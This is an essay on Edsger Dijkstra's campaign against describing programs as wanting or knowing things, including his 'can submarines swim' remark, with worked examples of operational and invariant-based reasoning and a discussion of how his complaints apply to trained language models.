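# Dijkstra's objection to saying that programs want and know things, and its use for trained AI systems

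## What Dijkstra objected to

Edsger Dijkstra (1930–2002) was a Dutch computer scientist who for about twenty-five years criticized programmers for saying that a program wants, knows, expects or believes something. He called this habit anthropomorphism, which means describing or understanding a non-human thing as if it had human traits. In *On anthropomorphism in science* (1985), a talk to philosophers in Austin, Texas, he recalled entering a lecture hall at a conference, hearing a sentence that began "When this guy wants to talk to that guy", and leaving immediately. The speaker was referring to two components of a computer network.

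Dijkstra was a leading figure in the field he criticized. Apt (2020), in *The Man Who Carried Computer Science on His Shoulders*, judges that he was probably the most discussed computer scientist of the 1970s and 1980s. In the mid-1950s he devised a method for finding the shortest route that navigation systems still use, and in 1972 he won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He was a professor at Eindhoven and, from 1984, at the University of Texas at Austin. Much of his writing was never published in a journal. From 1959 until the year of his death he wrote numbered reports, known by his initials as EWDs, which he photocopied himself and mailed to about twenty colleagues, some of whom made further copies. The last is EWD1318. His case against mental words (verbs and nouns of human psychology applied to a machine) is spread across these reports.

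Dijkstra's early career helps to explain his objection. In an August 2001 conversation, which Frana and Misa published as *An Interview With Edsger W. Dijkstra* (2010), he said that for his first five years he wrote programs for computers that his colleagues had not yet built. He could not test the programs, so he had to convince himself by argument that each one was correct, long before he made a doctrine of reasoning about programs without running them.

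### The campaign, 1975 to 2001

By his own account, Dijkstra's irritation began in the late 1950s, when the first American computing journals reached him in Amsterdam and he was shocked that they described machines as thinking things. In EWD498, *How do we tell truths that might hurt?* (18 June 1975), he listed truths that he thought his colleagues privately accepted but were too timid to say aloud. Most of them are insults to programming languages and to IBM. One, for which he gave no argument, is that using anthropomorphic terminology about computing systems is "a symptom of professional immaturity".

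He gave his argument later, in 1977, in EWD618, which he published in 1982 as *On Webster, Users, Bugs and Aristotle*. He claimed that mental words tempt people to identify with a program while it runs. He blamed the mathematician John von Neumann for bringing such words into computing, but cited no passage as evidence. He also compared the computing of his day to astronomy before it separated from astrology, and thought people in computing would not deserve to be called scientists until they had the courage to call a "bug" an "error".

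*The fruits of misunderstanding* (EWD854, 19 May 1983) surveys bad analogies in computing, and Dijkstra ranked anthropomorphism as the worst of them. By then he had come across programs described as "trying" and "wanting" to do things, and he warned readers against thinking such language harmless. He cared about how programmers reason, and gave the famous question of whether machines can think only a parenthesis, calling it as ill-posed and uninteresting as the question of whether submarines can swim.

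Dijkstra told the story of the two guys in a talk on 25 September 1985 (EWD936). In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (EWD1036), finished on 2 December 1988, he turned the complaint into a rule for university departments. Teachers should never refer to parts of programs or pieces of equipment in human terms, nor let their students do so. He suggested that departments consider fines of 25 cents for undergraduates, 50 cents for graduate students and five dollars for faculty members, and predicted that one semester's fines would pay for two scholarships.

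Dijkstra did not soften his objection in later years. In *Computing Science* (1999), a keynote address for March of that year, he repeated the line about professional immaturity and remarked that it still easily infuriated people. In the 2001 interview he said again that anthropomorphic terms force an "operational view" on whoever uses them.

Dijkstra did not always follow his own rule. Apt notes that he called a deadlock, in which parts of a system wait for each other for ever, the "deadly embrace". His problem about sharing resources was originally about a "Dining Quintuple", five diners at a table, whom his colleague Tony Hoare later turned into philosophers. In EWD854 Dijkstra called the trees in his garden "restless" and pointed out the slip to the reader.

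### Four complaints

Dijkstra ran his reasons together, often within a single paragraph. They come apart into four.

- Mental words tie the programmer to operational reasoning, that is, to understanding a program by following what happens, step by step, when it executes.
- They liken a discrete machine, in which the smallest change can alter everything, to a person, for whom a slightly harder push gives a slightly bigger result.
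- They bring in human connotations that nobody chose and that mostly do not fit.
- The related word "bug" suggests a creature that crept in from outside, and so hides the fact that a programmer made the error.

Of these objections, the one about operational reasoning plainly mattered most to Dijkstra. It appears in the texts of 1977, 1983, 1985 and 1988 and in his last interview. He connected the contrast between discrete machines and continuous people to mental words only in 1988. He objected to the word "bug" in 1977 and 1988.

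Dijkstra's fullest statement about connotations, in his 1985 talk, begins with a film shown at a meeting of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. About a hundred scientists watched amoebae under a microscope. For a long while it was like watching moving wallpaper. Then one amoeba began to divide. The two halves pulled apart until only a thread joined them, and when the thread broke, the whole room sighed with relief. Everyone present, including Dijkstra, had felt how much the two halves "wanted" to be free of each other.

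He used the film to show how little control people have over the habit. To show the harm it does, he used the example of falling stones. Ancient physics held that a stone falls because it wants to reach the centre of the earth, and that a heavier stone is more eager to get there. Galileo then found that the heavier stone falls no faster. Dijkstra joked that one could still defend the old explanation by saying that the heavier stone is more eager but also lazier. An explanation that can be adjusted to fit any result predicts nothing. His example from computing was a group of scientists who, he said, lost several years to a distinction between the "obligations" of a component's environment and the "responsibilities" of the component. He named neither the group nor the flaw in the distinction, so we have only his word for it. He also wrote in 1988 that every time he had met programs "wanting"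 or "knowing" things, avoidable confusion had resulted, but he did not count cases in any of these texts or compare programmers who used such words with programmers who did not. His case therefore depends mostly on argument, with anecdotes in support.

### Programs, runs and specifications

A very small program can show the few distinctions the argument depends on. A program is a text of exact instructions. For example, a program might have four instructions: read a whole number, double it, add one, and print the result.

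A run is one complete execution of the program on one input. With the input 3, the run goes from 3 to 6 to 7, and the program prints 7. A run takes place over time, while the program's text stays the same. Dijkstra recalled that even experts found it hard to keep the text and the run apart. At a 1959 meeting on the design of a programming language, the participants were discussing "scope", the stretch of program text over which a name keeps its meaning. Someone asked whether scopes extended "from here till then", mixing a place in the text with a moment in a run.

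A specification is an exact statement of what a program must achieve. For the small program, it could be that the number printed is odd whatever whole number goes in. The specification leaves the method open, so a program that always printed 1 would meet it too. In EWD1036, Dijkstra called a program only half of a conjecture and its specification the other half. The complete conjecture is that these four instructions always print an odd number, and the programmer's job, as he saw it, is to prove it.

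There are two ways to do that. Operational reasoning means following individual runs of the program. Input 3 gives 7, input 4 gives 9, and input 5 gives 11, all of which agree with the specification, but there is always another whole number to try. Non-operational reasoning means using the program text to prove things about all runs at once. Read as a formula, the text is 2*n* + 1, which is odd for every whole number *n*. This proof doesn't involve any order of events.

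We could also say that the same program wants an odd number and that, once it has doubled the input, it knows it must add one. Any programmer would understand this, and few would object. But each verb describes the program at some moment during a run, so whoever speaks this way is imagining the run from within. Dijkstra complained that such language ties reasoning about a program to imagining its runs. With four instructions, either way of reasoning works. His objection rests on programs so large that nobody could follow more than a tiny fraction of their possible runs.

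The small program also shows what he meant by discrete. Computers store numbers in binary, where 2 is 10 and 3 is 11. Changing the last bit of the 2 in the doubling instruction makes the program compute 3*n* + 1, which is even whenever *n* is odd. The smallest possible change to the instruction therefore breaks the specification for half of all inputs. Dijkstra thought that nothing in the life of a carpenter or a violinist prepares a person for this, because small errors there have small effects, as when a finger slightly out of place on the string gives a note slightly out of tune.

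### How a trained network differs

All of this concerned programs that people write. A trained network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that are adjusted automatically using data. A language model is a trained network that gives probabilities for the next piece of text. It can produce text by repeatedly drawing the next piece according to those probabilities.

A complete specimen fits on a few pages. Karpathy, in *microgpt* (2026), wrote out everything needed to train a tiny language model and to run it. Karpathy counts 200 lines and calls the thing an art project. Its data are a list of people's names. Its weights number 4,192, and at the start each of them is a small random number. Training then repeats one procedure 1,000 times. The program takes a name from the list and, at each position in it, multiplies and adds its way through the weights to a probability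 for each of 27 symbols: the 26 letters and a marker for the edge of a name. It scores the result with a quantity called the loss,

L = −(1/*n*) (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ),

where *n* is the number of positions and each *p* is the probability that the network gave to the symbol that really came next. High probabilities for the right symbols make L small. The program next works out, for every single weight, whether L would rise or fall if that weight were slightly larger, and shifts all the weights a little in the directions that tend to lower L. After the last round the weights stay fixed, and the program prints twenty new names, drawing each letter at random according to the network's probabilities.

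The 200 lines are the same before training and after it. Run with the first, random weights, they would print strings of arbitrary letters; with the trained weights they print things that look like names. The whole difference is in the 4,192 numbers, and Karpathy picked none of them. (A mental word gets in all the same. Karpathy's comment on the line that creates the weights explains that they store "the knowledge of the model".)

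Commercial language models work on the same plan but are much larger. Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral released for download in October 2026, has one trillion of them, roughly 240 million times as many as microgpt. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that 49 billion of these weights take part in computing any one piece of text, and that training used 4,000 specialised processors for about two months. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI's researchers write that they design the rules of training but not the particular behaviours that come out of it, and that no human can easily decipher the resulting web of connections.

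So a language model is still a program, and it still has runs. The other half of Dijkstra's conjecture, the functional specification, is harder to find. The loss is exact, but it only scores the network on examples and doesn't specify what the network must do with an input unlike any of them. Nobody has defined "gives a good answer" precisely enough to prove that a network does it. Nor did anyone derive the weights from a specification, the way Dijkstra wanted programs to be derived.

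Dijkstra objected to mental words for programs that somebody had written, line by line, to do a stated job. Nobody writes a trained AI system's weights that way, and this raises a different problem for each of his four complaints. If operational reasoning is a waste of effort, there must be something better to do with the program text, and it is not obvious what that would be when the text is a trillion numbers. The contrast between discrete machines and continuous people is less sharp for trained systems, because training depends on tiny changes in the weights having mostly tiny effects on the loss. Human connotations were foreign to a network component in 1985, but a language model's weights come from fitting human writing. And a programmer who calls an error a "bug" is dodging the blame only if the programmer wrote the error. How much of his case holds for trained systems is an open question,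 and the answer may differ among the four complaints.

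## The question whether submarines can swim

Dijkstra's campaign against mental words is much less famous than one joke from it, in which he compared the question whether machines can think with the question whether submarines can swim. He made the comparison in at least five texts between 1983 and 1989, each time in slightly different words.

### The versions

The earliest of the five is *The fruits of misunderstanding*, dated 19 May 1983. Dijkstra wrote that he had declined that morning to write a popular article on "Can machines think?" and had told the editor that the question was as "ill-posed and uninteresting" as "Can submarines swim?" The editor, a social scientist, thought both questions were very interesting.

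By November Dijkstra was using the joke against the question whether computers can think. In *On IPW's* (EWD867), a position paper for a panel on computers and society, he called that question "just as relevant and just as meaningful" as the one about submarines, and regretted that even Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose name is on the prize Dijkstra had won, let himself be drawn into discussing it. The title stands for "intelligent prayer wheels", Dijkstra's name for home computers that produce prayers nobody has prayed before. People usually cite the version of a year later, from *The threats to computing science* (EWD898), a keynote address at a conference in Austin on 16–18 November 1984. There he complained that the fathers of the field had been "pretty confusing", including Turing, who had looked for criteria to settle a question "about as relevant as the question of whether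 Submarines Can Swim".

In his 1985 talk to philosophers, *On anthropomorphism in science*, Dijkstra recommended the comparison as the proper response to anyone who raises the question. The fifth text, EWD1056, was written in Dutch in July 1989 and uses the comparison in its title, which van Tuyl (2012) translates as *How unimportant it is whether submarines can swim*. In it, Dijkstra retold the story of the editor, who had now become a sociologist and replied by letter. In the 1983 version, the refusal and the reply seem to happen on the same morning, so he may have polished the anecdote a little.

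Most people know a different sentence, in which the question about computers is "no more interesting than the question of whether a submarine can swim". The Quotations Page's *Quotations by Author* and the University of Scranton's *Memorable Quotes from Edsger Dijkstra (1930-2002)* both print it without a work or date. It appears in none of the four English texts. PrivacyTools' *Edsger W. Dijkstra*, a copy of the Wikiquote page, lists only the 1984 wording among its sourced quotations. Even the *Memorial Resolution* (2003) from his own university, UT Austin, gives an unsourced variant, in which the question about computers "is like" the one about submarines. Dijkstra may have said either version in a lecture, but it is at least as likely that somebody turned his 1983 remark, with its "uninteresting", into a neater line.

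The choice of adjective matters because an ill-posed question has no definite answer until somebody fixes its terms, while an irrelevant one may have an answer, but nothing in computing depends on it. Calling a question uninteresting, as the popular version does, may only report the speaker's taste. Dijkstra had his own reason for calling the question irrelevant, which the UT Austin resolution quotes from a 1988 essay. He thought imitating the human mind was a silly use of machines and would rather "use them to mimic something better".

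It is less certain that Dijkstra invented the comparison. On 12 August 2002, six days after his death, palma (2002) suggested in a mailing list message, *on subs and witticism*, that the idea might have come from the linguist Noam Chomsky instead. The message gives no text or date for Chomsky's version, while Dijkstra's goes back to May 1983.

### Turing's own verdict

Dijkstra's jibe at Turing is odd, because Turing had dismissed the same question 33 years earlier, and more harshly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing wrote in his 1950 paper that the question whether machines can think was "too meaningless" to deserve discussion. He replaced it with a question about a game. In the original parlour game, a player questions hidden people and tries to guess from their answers who is a man and who is a woman. In Turing's version, the player has to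 tell a machine from a person. People can test whether a digital computer can do well at this game.

So both men thought the original question defective, but Dijkstra dropped it and Turing looked for a better one. The American magazine The New Atlantis quotes Turing's prediction that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. That is a sensible prediction if the question is about words. The magazine reads more into it, as Turing's way of saying that he thought computers can think.

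*Fair play for machines* (2013), a blog essay, suggests another purpose for the game. A few years before 1950, Turing had asked for "fair play" for machines, because people forgive a mathematician who blunders while trying out a new technique but would not forgive a machine. The game hides the machine's looks and voice, which might prejudice the player against it. On this reading, Turing thought the word "think" was worth arguing over because people unfairly refuse to apply it to machines. *Fair play for machines* criticizes Chomsky for quoting "too meaningless" in an interview as if Turing had found the whole subject of thinking machines unimportant. That criticism seems right, and part of it also applies to Dijkstra, who presented Turing as trying to settle whether machines can think and did not mention that Turing had set that question aside.

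### The argument inside the joke

In the English texts, Dijkstra never explained why asking whether machines can think is like asking whether submarines can swim, but the reasoning is easy to supply. Two engineers could agree on everything about how a submarine moves, from how its propeller drives it to how its tanks make it dive and rise, and still disagree about whether it swims. No further measurement would settle the matter, because their disagreement would be about an English verb. Dijkstra's claim is that "think" works the same way. Once we know what a machine does and how it does it, whether to say that it thinks is a choice of words, and no further fact makes that choice right or wrong.

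Chomsky drew the same conclusion from other examples. In a passage that Quotewise, a quotation site, attributes to him without naming a work, he compares asking whether a computer plays chess or translates Chinese with asking whether airplanes or people can fly. He notes that the "flight" of an Olympic long jumper is only an order of magnitude short of the best chicken's. These are "questions of decision, not fact", and the decision is whether to stretch an ordinary word. *Fair play for machines* objects that no single decision is involved, because attitudes to machines change slowly across a whole society. This is a fair point about the word "decision", but it doesn't identify a fact that would settle the question.

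Languages differ in what their verb for "swim" covers. Russian uses one verb, *plavat'*, for fish, human swimmers and ships, so it applies to submarines too. Dutch, like English, normally distinguishes swimming (*zwemmen*) from what vessels do (*varen*), so the joke still works in the Dutch version that the trade magazine Computable prints. Nobody thinks Russian submarines move through the water differently from others, which is good evidence for Dijkstra's view that the verb adds no fact about the vessel.

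Within each language, the question has an answer that any competent speaker can give, which is evidence against calling it ill-posed. The computer scientist Thakkar, in *Can Submarines Swim?*, says that in English a submarine does not swim, whereas a fish does, with muscle and bone. Thakkar quotes the popular version of Dijkstra's joke with approval, but turns his refusal to answer into a "no".

Other writers have used the remark to support the opposite view. Nintil's *All aboard the Turing Submarine* quotes a line from *Smithsonian Magazine* that attributes to Chomsky the idea that a submarine is no less an achievement because it can't do the backstroke. The essay complains that people use such remarks to argue that only performance matters and that it is pointless to ask what the machine is really doing. Dijkstra would probably have disagreed with them, since he asked for proofs from the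 program text. His remark was meant to end the debate about whether machines think, but it is now also used as a title for that debate. Jelinek's *Hinton versus Chomsky* uses "Can Submarines Swim?" as the title of a piece on whether language models understand meaning, as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton maintains and Chomsky denies.

### Does "think" have a replacement?

Dijkstra's comparison depends on both a flexible verb and another description of the submarine. We can do without "swims" because the other description covers everything we wanted to know, such as whether the submarine will reach port and how soon. The programs Dijkstra had in mind also had such a description. The formula 2*n* + 1 covers everything that the four-instruction program does, so we lose nothing by not saying that it "wants" an odd number.

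A language model also has a complete description, the arithmetic it performs with its weights. But nobody can tell from a trillion numbers whether the model will handle a new kind of problem. People who ask "does it really think, or does it just repeat things?" often want to know this. Their question is badly worded, but it is a question of fact and could be asked without the word "think". The submarine comparison is also weak because, although we can list the differences between a fish's tail and a propeller, we have no complete account of human thinking to compare with the model's arithmetic.

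Some people who ask whether a machine thinks mean to ask whether it has experiences. *Fair play for machines* reports Turing's reply that we credit other people with consciousness based on what they say and do, so we should judge machines by the same standard. That is a rule for judging fairly, and it doesn't show that the question has no right answer. Once someone knows how a submarine works, no comparable question about it remains, so Dijkstra's comparison cannot dispose of this one.

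Where "think" only means doing a task well, though, people can largely do without the word. For example, a language model can write a mathematical proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step against the rules of logic. The rules are the same whoever or whatever wrote the proof. If every step passes, the theorem is proved, and mathematicians can build on it without agreeing on whether the model thought.

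Checking a model's proof against the statement of the theorem is the sort of judgment Dijkstra hoped for. It depends on an exact specification, which the theorem's statement supplies but most requests to a language model lack. The check also covers only the finished proof. We can't learn from it how the model found the proof or what it will manage next, and anyone who wants to know those things still has to find words for what goes on inside the model.

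### Only a word, or a harmful word

The submarine joke fits poorly with the rest of Dijkstra's campaign against mental words. In *The fruits of misunderstanding*, it comes only a few paragraphs after he warns that such words are not harmless. But if "thinks" is only a convention, like *plavat'* for ships, it is hard to see why a university should fine anyone for using it.

He was not consistent about the convention either. In both *On IPW's* and the 1985 talk, he mocked Edmund Berkeley's popular 1949 book, *Giant Brains, or Machines that Think*, by announcing a companion volume, *Giant Hearts, or Machines that Fall in Love*. In 1985 he added *Giant Souls, or Machines that Believe in God*, whose machines, he joked, could believe in God much faster than you. He meant the invented titles to show how "preposterous" the real one was. But if whether machines think depends only on how far we choose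 to stretch a word, Berkeley's title can't be preposterous, only a usage Dijkstra disliked. The joke about hearts and souls works because readers feel that machines can't fall in love or believe in God.

*On anthropomorphism in science* comes closest to reconciling the two positions, because in it Dijkstra ranked the problems that anthropomorphism causes. He considered the question whether machines can think the least of them, and dismissed it with the submarine comparison. He called it "more serious" that people who talk about machines as if they were human also start to talk about humans as if they were machines. He gave the example of computer-assisted learning, saying that its advocates reduced education to something like building up conditional reflexes. They thought Pavlov's dog captured the essence of mankind, whereas Dijkstra said he knew from close observation that it captures only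 a minute fraction of what is involved in being a dog. He thought the damage within computing was "perhaps even more devastating", because describing programs in mental terms keeps programmers reasoning about them by imagining their runs.

Dijkstra was worried about how a way of speaking affects the people who adopt it. A convention can be neither true nor false and still be a bad one. XIV and 14 are the same number, and no fact decides between the two notations, but multiplying is harder in Roman numerals. Dijkstra thought notations in general affect their users. In *The threats to computing science* he observed that a musician is shaped by the instrument he plays, and that the notation people reason in shapes them too. Saying that submarines swim is harmless because no engineer would design one differently as a result. "Thinks" and "wants" are harmful, on this account, because programmers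 do act on what the words suggest.

I think this removes the contradiction, but it makes the case against mental words depend on evidence about what people do after using them. Dijkstra had little such evidence for the second of his three troubles. Pavlov was conditioning dogs decades before there were electronic computers, so the mechanical picture of learning cannot have come from talk of thinking machines. Such talk may still have helped the picture spread. Thakkar similarly complains that cognitive scientists today speak of "neural bandwidth" and "memory encoding" so fluently that the comparison of brain and computer has become a dogma.

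The reconciliation also means that Dijkstra can't call the question "uninteresting". In Douglas Hofstadter's dialogue *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, Pat concludes that it is "all just a question of words", and Sandy replies that the words are emotionally charged. If words have effects, whether people should say that machines think is a practical question, and Dijkstra spent twenty-five years on it. The editor who found the submarines interesting had a point, at least as a social scientist. Six months after turning him down, Dijkstra described in *On IPW’s* how advertisers had misled the public about computers, partly by presenting machines as good at whatever people are bad at. One company was selling "Thought Processors", and its advertisement suggested that buying one was enough to become vice president.

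## The argument that mental words tie programmers to step-by-step reasoning

Dijkstra set out his main argument, that mental words tie programmers to operational reasoning, most fully in 1985, in *On anthropomorphism in science*. To say that a component "wants" something is to identify with it and see its situation from within. But people see themselves as existing in time, so a programmer who identifies with a component will think about what it does first and what it does next. A program of any size has far more possible runs than anyone can follow. The programmer therefore considers some of them and misses others, and the resulting designs are "full of bugs". (Dijkstra used the forbidden word himself here.)

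Dijkstra thought that treating programs as people gave programmers a "mental block" against the only effective way of working, and he warned that the habit could ruin the American computer industry. He saw a milder form of the same trouble in mathematics. We tip a bottle and the wine flows, so we learn to sort events into causes and effects, and then we look for the same order where there is none. Pythagoras's theorem is usually stated as "if the angle is right, then *a*² + *b*² = *c*²", although the converse is also true, so the two conditions are equivalent. Dijkstra claimed that proofs which overlook such symmetries are often two or four times as long as they need to be. In computing, he blamed the same habit for hiding the symmetry between sending a message and receiving one.

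The last step of the argument, that there are too many runs to follow, is the easiest to confirm because it only requires counting.

### Too many cases to check

Dijkstra's own example, in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, is a puzzle about a chessboard rather than a program. Two opposite corner squares are cut off the board, leaving 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each of which covers two neighbouring squares, cover what remains? The total area is the same. We could try one arrangement after another, but that would take a very long time. The intact board has 12,988,816 different coverings, which gives an idea of the size of the search.

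A domino always covers one white square and one black one, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. Opposite corners of a chessboard have the same colour, so removing them leaves 30 squares of that colour and 32 of the other, and the dominoes can't cover the board. The proof doesn't require trying any arrangements. It also holds for every rectangle whose sides have even length, and there are infinitely many of those, so no search could check them all. Dijkstra advised dealing with all the members of a set by ignoring them and working with the set's definition. For a programmer, the set is all the possible runs of a program, and the program text defines it.

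In December 1989 the magazine *Communications of the ACM* printed this talk with replies from seven colleagues and an introduction by its editor, *Teaching Computing Science* (Denning, 1989). Two of the colleagues attacked the example. Richard Hamming, a Turing Award winner, called it "fallacious" to conclude from one puzzle that all programs would benefit in the same way. Jacques Cohen, of Brandeis University, pointed out that some problems have no known short cut. The proof that four colours are enough for any map, for example, depends on a long search by computer. Both are right that a neat argument may not exist, or that nobody may find it. The four-colour proof only partly supports Cohen, though, because mathematicians first needed a general argument to reduce infinitely many maps to a finite list that a computer could check.

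In programming, the number of cases grows fastest when several programs run at once and share data. Such programs are nondeterministic, which means that the same programs with the same input can behave differently on different occasions, depending on how their steps happen to mix. Lampson (2023), in *Programming Concurrent Systems*, gives this as the reason they are hard to reason about. Suppose that two processes (programs in the course of running) have 10 steps each. Each process keeps its own steps in order, so choosing which 10 of the 20 places in the sequence go to the first process fixes everything. The number of possible orders is

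20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756.

With a third process of 10 steps, the number rises to about 5.5 trillion.

Dijkstra's *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* (1971) gives a smaller example of what can go wrong. Two processes share a number *n*, and each adds one to it whenever a certain event happens. The machine does this in three instructions: it copies *n* to a private location, adds one there, and copies the result back to *n*. Dijkstra doesn't count the possible orders, but if both processes do this at about the same time, their six instructions can mix in 20 ways. In two of these, one process finishes before the other starts, and *n* correctly goes up by two. In the other 18, both processes copy the same old value of *n* and write back the same new value, so one event goes uncounted. Tests may not reveal the error for months, because in practice one process usually completes its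 three instructions without interruption.

Dijkstra's remedy in 1971 was to make the three instructions indivisible, so that a second process cannot start on them until the first has finished. This reduces the 20 possible orders to two, both of which give the right answer. The property is called atomicity, and Lampson writes that it lets programmers reason as though most of the program did one thing at a time. Without it, Dijkstra warned, the number of cases for *N* processes would grow like 2 to the power *N*. The remedy changes the program so that it has few enough cases to consider, and the programmer can go on thinking about runs.

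### One program, two ways of reasoning

Dijkstra's other escape, reasoning from the text alone, is easiest to see in a program with a loop. The following program divides a whole number *a* by a whole number *b*, using only subtraction:

```
q, r := 0, a
while r ≥ b:
    q, r := q + 1, r − b
```

The first line sets *q* to 0 and *r* to *a*. As long as *r* is at least *b*, the program adds 1 to *q* and subtracts *b* from *r*. When it stops, *q* should be the number of times *b* goes into *a*, and *r* should be the remainder.

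The operational way to check this is to follow a run. For *a* = 17 and *b* = 5, it goes as follows.

| Passes through the loop | *q* | *r* | *q* × 5 + *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 17 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 17 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 17 |

The program now stops, because 2 is less than 5, and the answer is 3 with remainder 2. The answer is correct, but this run covers only one pair of numbers. If *a* and *b* are ordinary 32-bit numbers, there are about 18 billion billion pairs, and a machine that checked a billion of them every second would take almost 600 years.

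The last column of the table suggests a better way, because its value never changes. The equation *a* = *q*·*b* + *r* is an invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass through the loop. It is true at the start, since 0·*b* + *a* = *a*. One pass replaces *q*·*b* + *r* with (*q* + 1)·*b* + (*r* − *b*), which multiplies out to *q*·*b* + *r* again. So the equation still holds when the loop stops, whatever the numbers were and however many passes there have been. At that point *r* is less than *b*. If *a* was not negative, *r* isn't negative either, because the program subtracts *b* only when *r* is at least that large. Together these facts give

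*a* = *q*·*b* + *r*, with 0 ≤ *r* < *b*,

which is exactly what it means for *q* to be the quotient and *r* the remainder.

The last step of the proof is to show that the loop stops. If *b* is at least 1, *r* gets smaller with every pass and cannot go below zero, so the loop must stop. If *b* is 0, *r* never changes and the program runs for ever. Anyone who writes out the proof finds this problem, because the last step fails unless *b* is at least 1, but the table for 17 and 5 does not show it.

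The example supports Dijkstra's view that proof gives more certainty for less work than operational reasoning. It also shows that the two methods are less separate than he made them sound. The proof still considers what one pass through the loop does, although it never follows a whole run, and the table that suggested the invariant was a piece of operational reasoning. Richard Karp, an algorithm designer who had won the 1985 Turing Award, made a similar point about mathematics in his reply in Denning's collection. He said that mathematicians discover truths by trial and error, using pictures, examples and intuitions about time, and prove them afterwards.

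### From the word to the habit

Even if reasoning about a program's runs is as wasteful as Dijkstra said, his objection to "wants" and "knows" fails unless those words make programmers reason that way, and he never showed that they do.

Programmers can reason step by step without mental words, as the table above shows by following a run using only numbers. They can also use mental words to describe every run at once. "The program never forgets any part of *a*: whatever it takes from *r*, it remembers in *q*" loosely states the invariant, which applies to all runs. Likewise, "the program never wants to subtract more than it has left" means that *r* never becomes negative.

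Dijkstra's wording became stronger over the years, though he added no evidence. In 1983, in *The fruits of misunderstanding*, he wrote that mental words invite the programmer to identify with the running program and that this "almost forces" operational reasoning on him. In 1985 he dropped the "almost". In 1988, in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, he called the comparison with people "paralyzing" because it "effectively prevents" any other kind of reasoning.

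Dijkstra's early papers contain some evidence for his claim and some against it. The best support comes from *Cooperating sequential processes* (1965), lecture notes for his students in Eindhoven. In it he describes an electrical circuit that finds the largest of four numbers. Six switches each compare two of the numbers. They all move at once, and the order in which they settle makes no difference. He then asks his readers to look at the same diagram again and "place ourselves in the mind of the electron" that enters at the top and wonders where to go. He imagines the electron asking whether the first number is smaller than the second, and until it has the answer it doesn't know which question comes next. Read this way, the diagram shows three comparisons made one after another instead of six made at once. Dijkstra was therefore using identification with a machine to get his students to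 think in terms of time, twenty years before he complained that it has this effect.

The rest of the notes fit his later claim much less well. They deal mainly with mutual exclusion, the problem of ensuring that only one process at a time is in its "critical section", the part of its program where it uses shared data. Processes "want" to enter their critical sections and "decide" to do so, and a process waiting for data "does not know it yet" when the data have arrived. Dijkstra tries several solutions that fail. In one, each process checks whether the other is inside and goes in if it isn't. He refutes this solution by describing a single run in which both processes check at nearly the same moment and both "conclude" that it is safe to enter. He then presents a correct solution by the Dutch mathematician Th. J. Dekker and proves that it works in every run, whatever the relative speeds of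 the processes. In that proof, he remarks that one of the processes can enter its critical section "gaily".

These notes, then, use the same vocabulary for both kinds of reasoning. Operational reasoning is also right for the failed solutions, because one bad run is enough to show that a program is wrong. It is similarly suited to finding out why a program failed. If a program "couldn't find" a file, programmers ask which file it was looking for, where it looked and why it looked there. These questions are about one particular run, and no proof about every possible run would answer them.

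The 1971 paper is a clearer counterexample, because its central proof is a model of the method that Dijkstra later said mental words prevent. It concerns any number of processes that share a semaphore, a whole number that can never be negative. A process lowers the semaphore by one before it enters its critical section and raises it by one when it leaves. If the semaphore is 0, the process has to wait, or as Dijkstra put it, to "go to sleep". The semaphore starts at 1, and he considers the quantity

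*K* = the semaphore + the number of processes in their critical sections.

At the start the semaphore is 1 and no process is inside, so *K* is 1 + 0 = 1. Each entry takes one from the semaphore and adds one to the number of processes inside, and each exit does the opposite, so *K* is always 1. Since the semaphore is never negative, at most one process can be inside. Like the argument for the division program, this one doesn't require anyone to follow a run. Dijkstra adds that when all the processes are outside, the semaphore is 1, which lets in "the first process that wants to enter". The word "wants" does no harm there because it has a definite meaning, namely that the process has reached the instruction for requesting entry.

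The same paper contains the problem of the dining philosophers, in which five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same time, they wait for ever. Dijkstra worked out a solution by giving each philosopher a number, 0 for thinking and 2 for eating, and asking which changes could break the rule that neighbours never eat together. Only a change from 0 to 2 can, so he put a third state between them, numbered 1, and called it "hungry". A hungry philosopher may start to eat as soon as neither neighbour is eating. This needs to be checked only for a philosopher who has just become hungry and for the two neighbours of one who has just stopped eating. Dijkstra presented this as a formal derivation, and it led him to use a human word for one of the states.

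Dijkstra then noticed that two neighbours might take turns eating in a way that never gives the philosopher between them a chance. He called this starvation by a "conspiration", or conspiracy, of the neighbours. The human word is a little misleading, since no philosopher has to plan anything and unlucky timing is enough. Dijkstra still saw the danger, and he suggested adding a state called "very hungry".

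Teachers still use mental words to state facts about all runs of a program. *Programming Paradigms*, a set of lecture slides based on a 2006 textbook by Mordechai Ben-Ari, defines a system as free from starvation if any process that "tries" to enter its critical section must succeed. The slides then write this definition in logical notation, with "trying" as one of the symbols.

Dijkstra's 1971 proof about *K* is still sound with the word "wants" in it, so he could not have defended himself well by saying that he wrote these papers before he began his campaign in 1975 and had since learned better. He could more plausibly have answered that he was an unusually careful thinker, and that words which did him no harm might still trap most programmers. But his claim would then be about what usually happens to programmers, and would need evidence from observing them.

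### What his colleagues said in 1989

Of the seven people who replied to Dijkstra's talk in Denning's collection, three discussed mental words. David Parnas, a software engineer, agreed with him. He recalled that his engineering teachers had repeatedly shown their students "the folly of using anthropomorphic analogies". He wrote that no engineer speaks of electrons that "want" to cross a capacitor (a device that stores electric charge on two plates), and that engineers instead calculate the strength of the electric field between the plates. His claim about how people talk is too strong, since many physics and chemistry teachers say that electrons want things, and Dijkstra himself had once described an electron wondering where to go. But Parnas's example shows what a good replacement for mental words looks like. The field calculation gives a value for every point between the plates without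 requiring anyone to imagine a single electron's journey.

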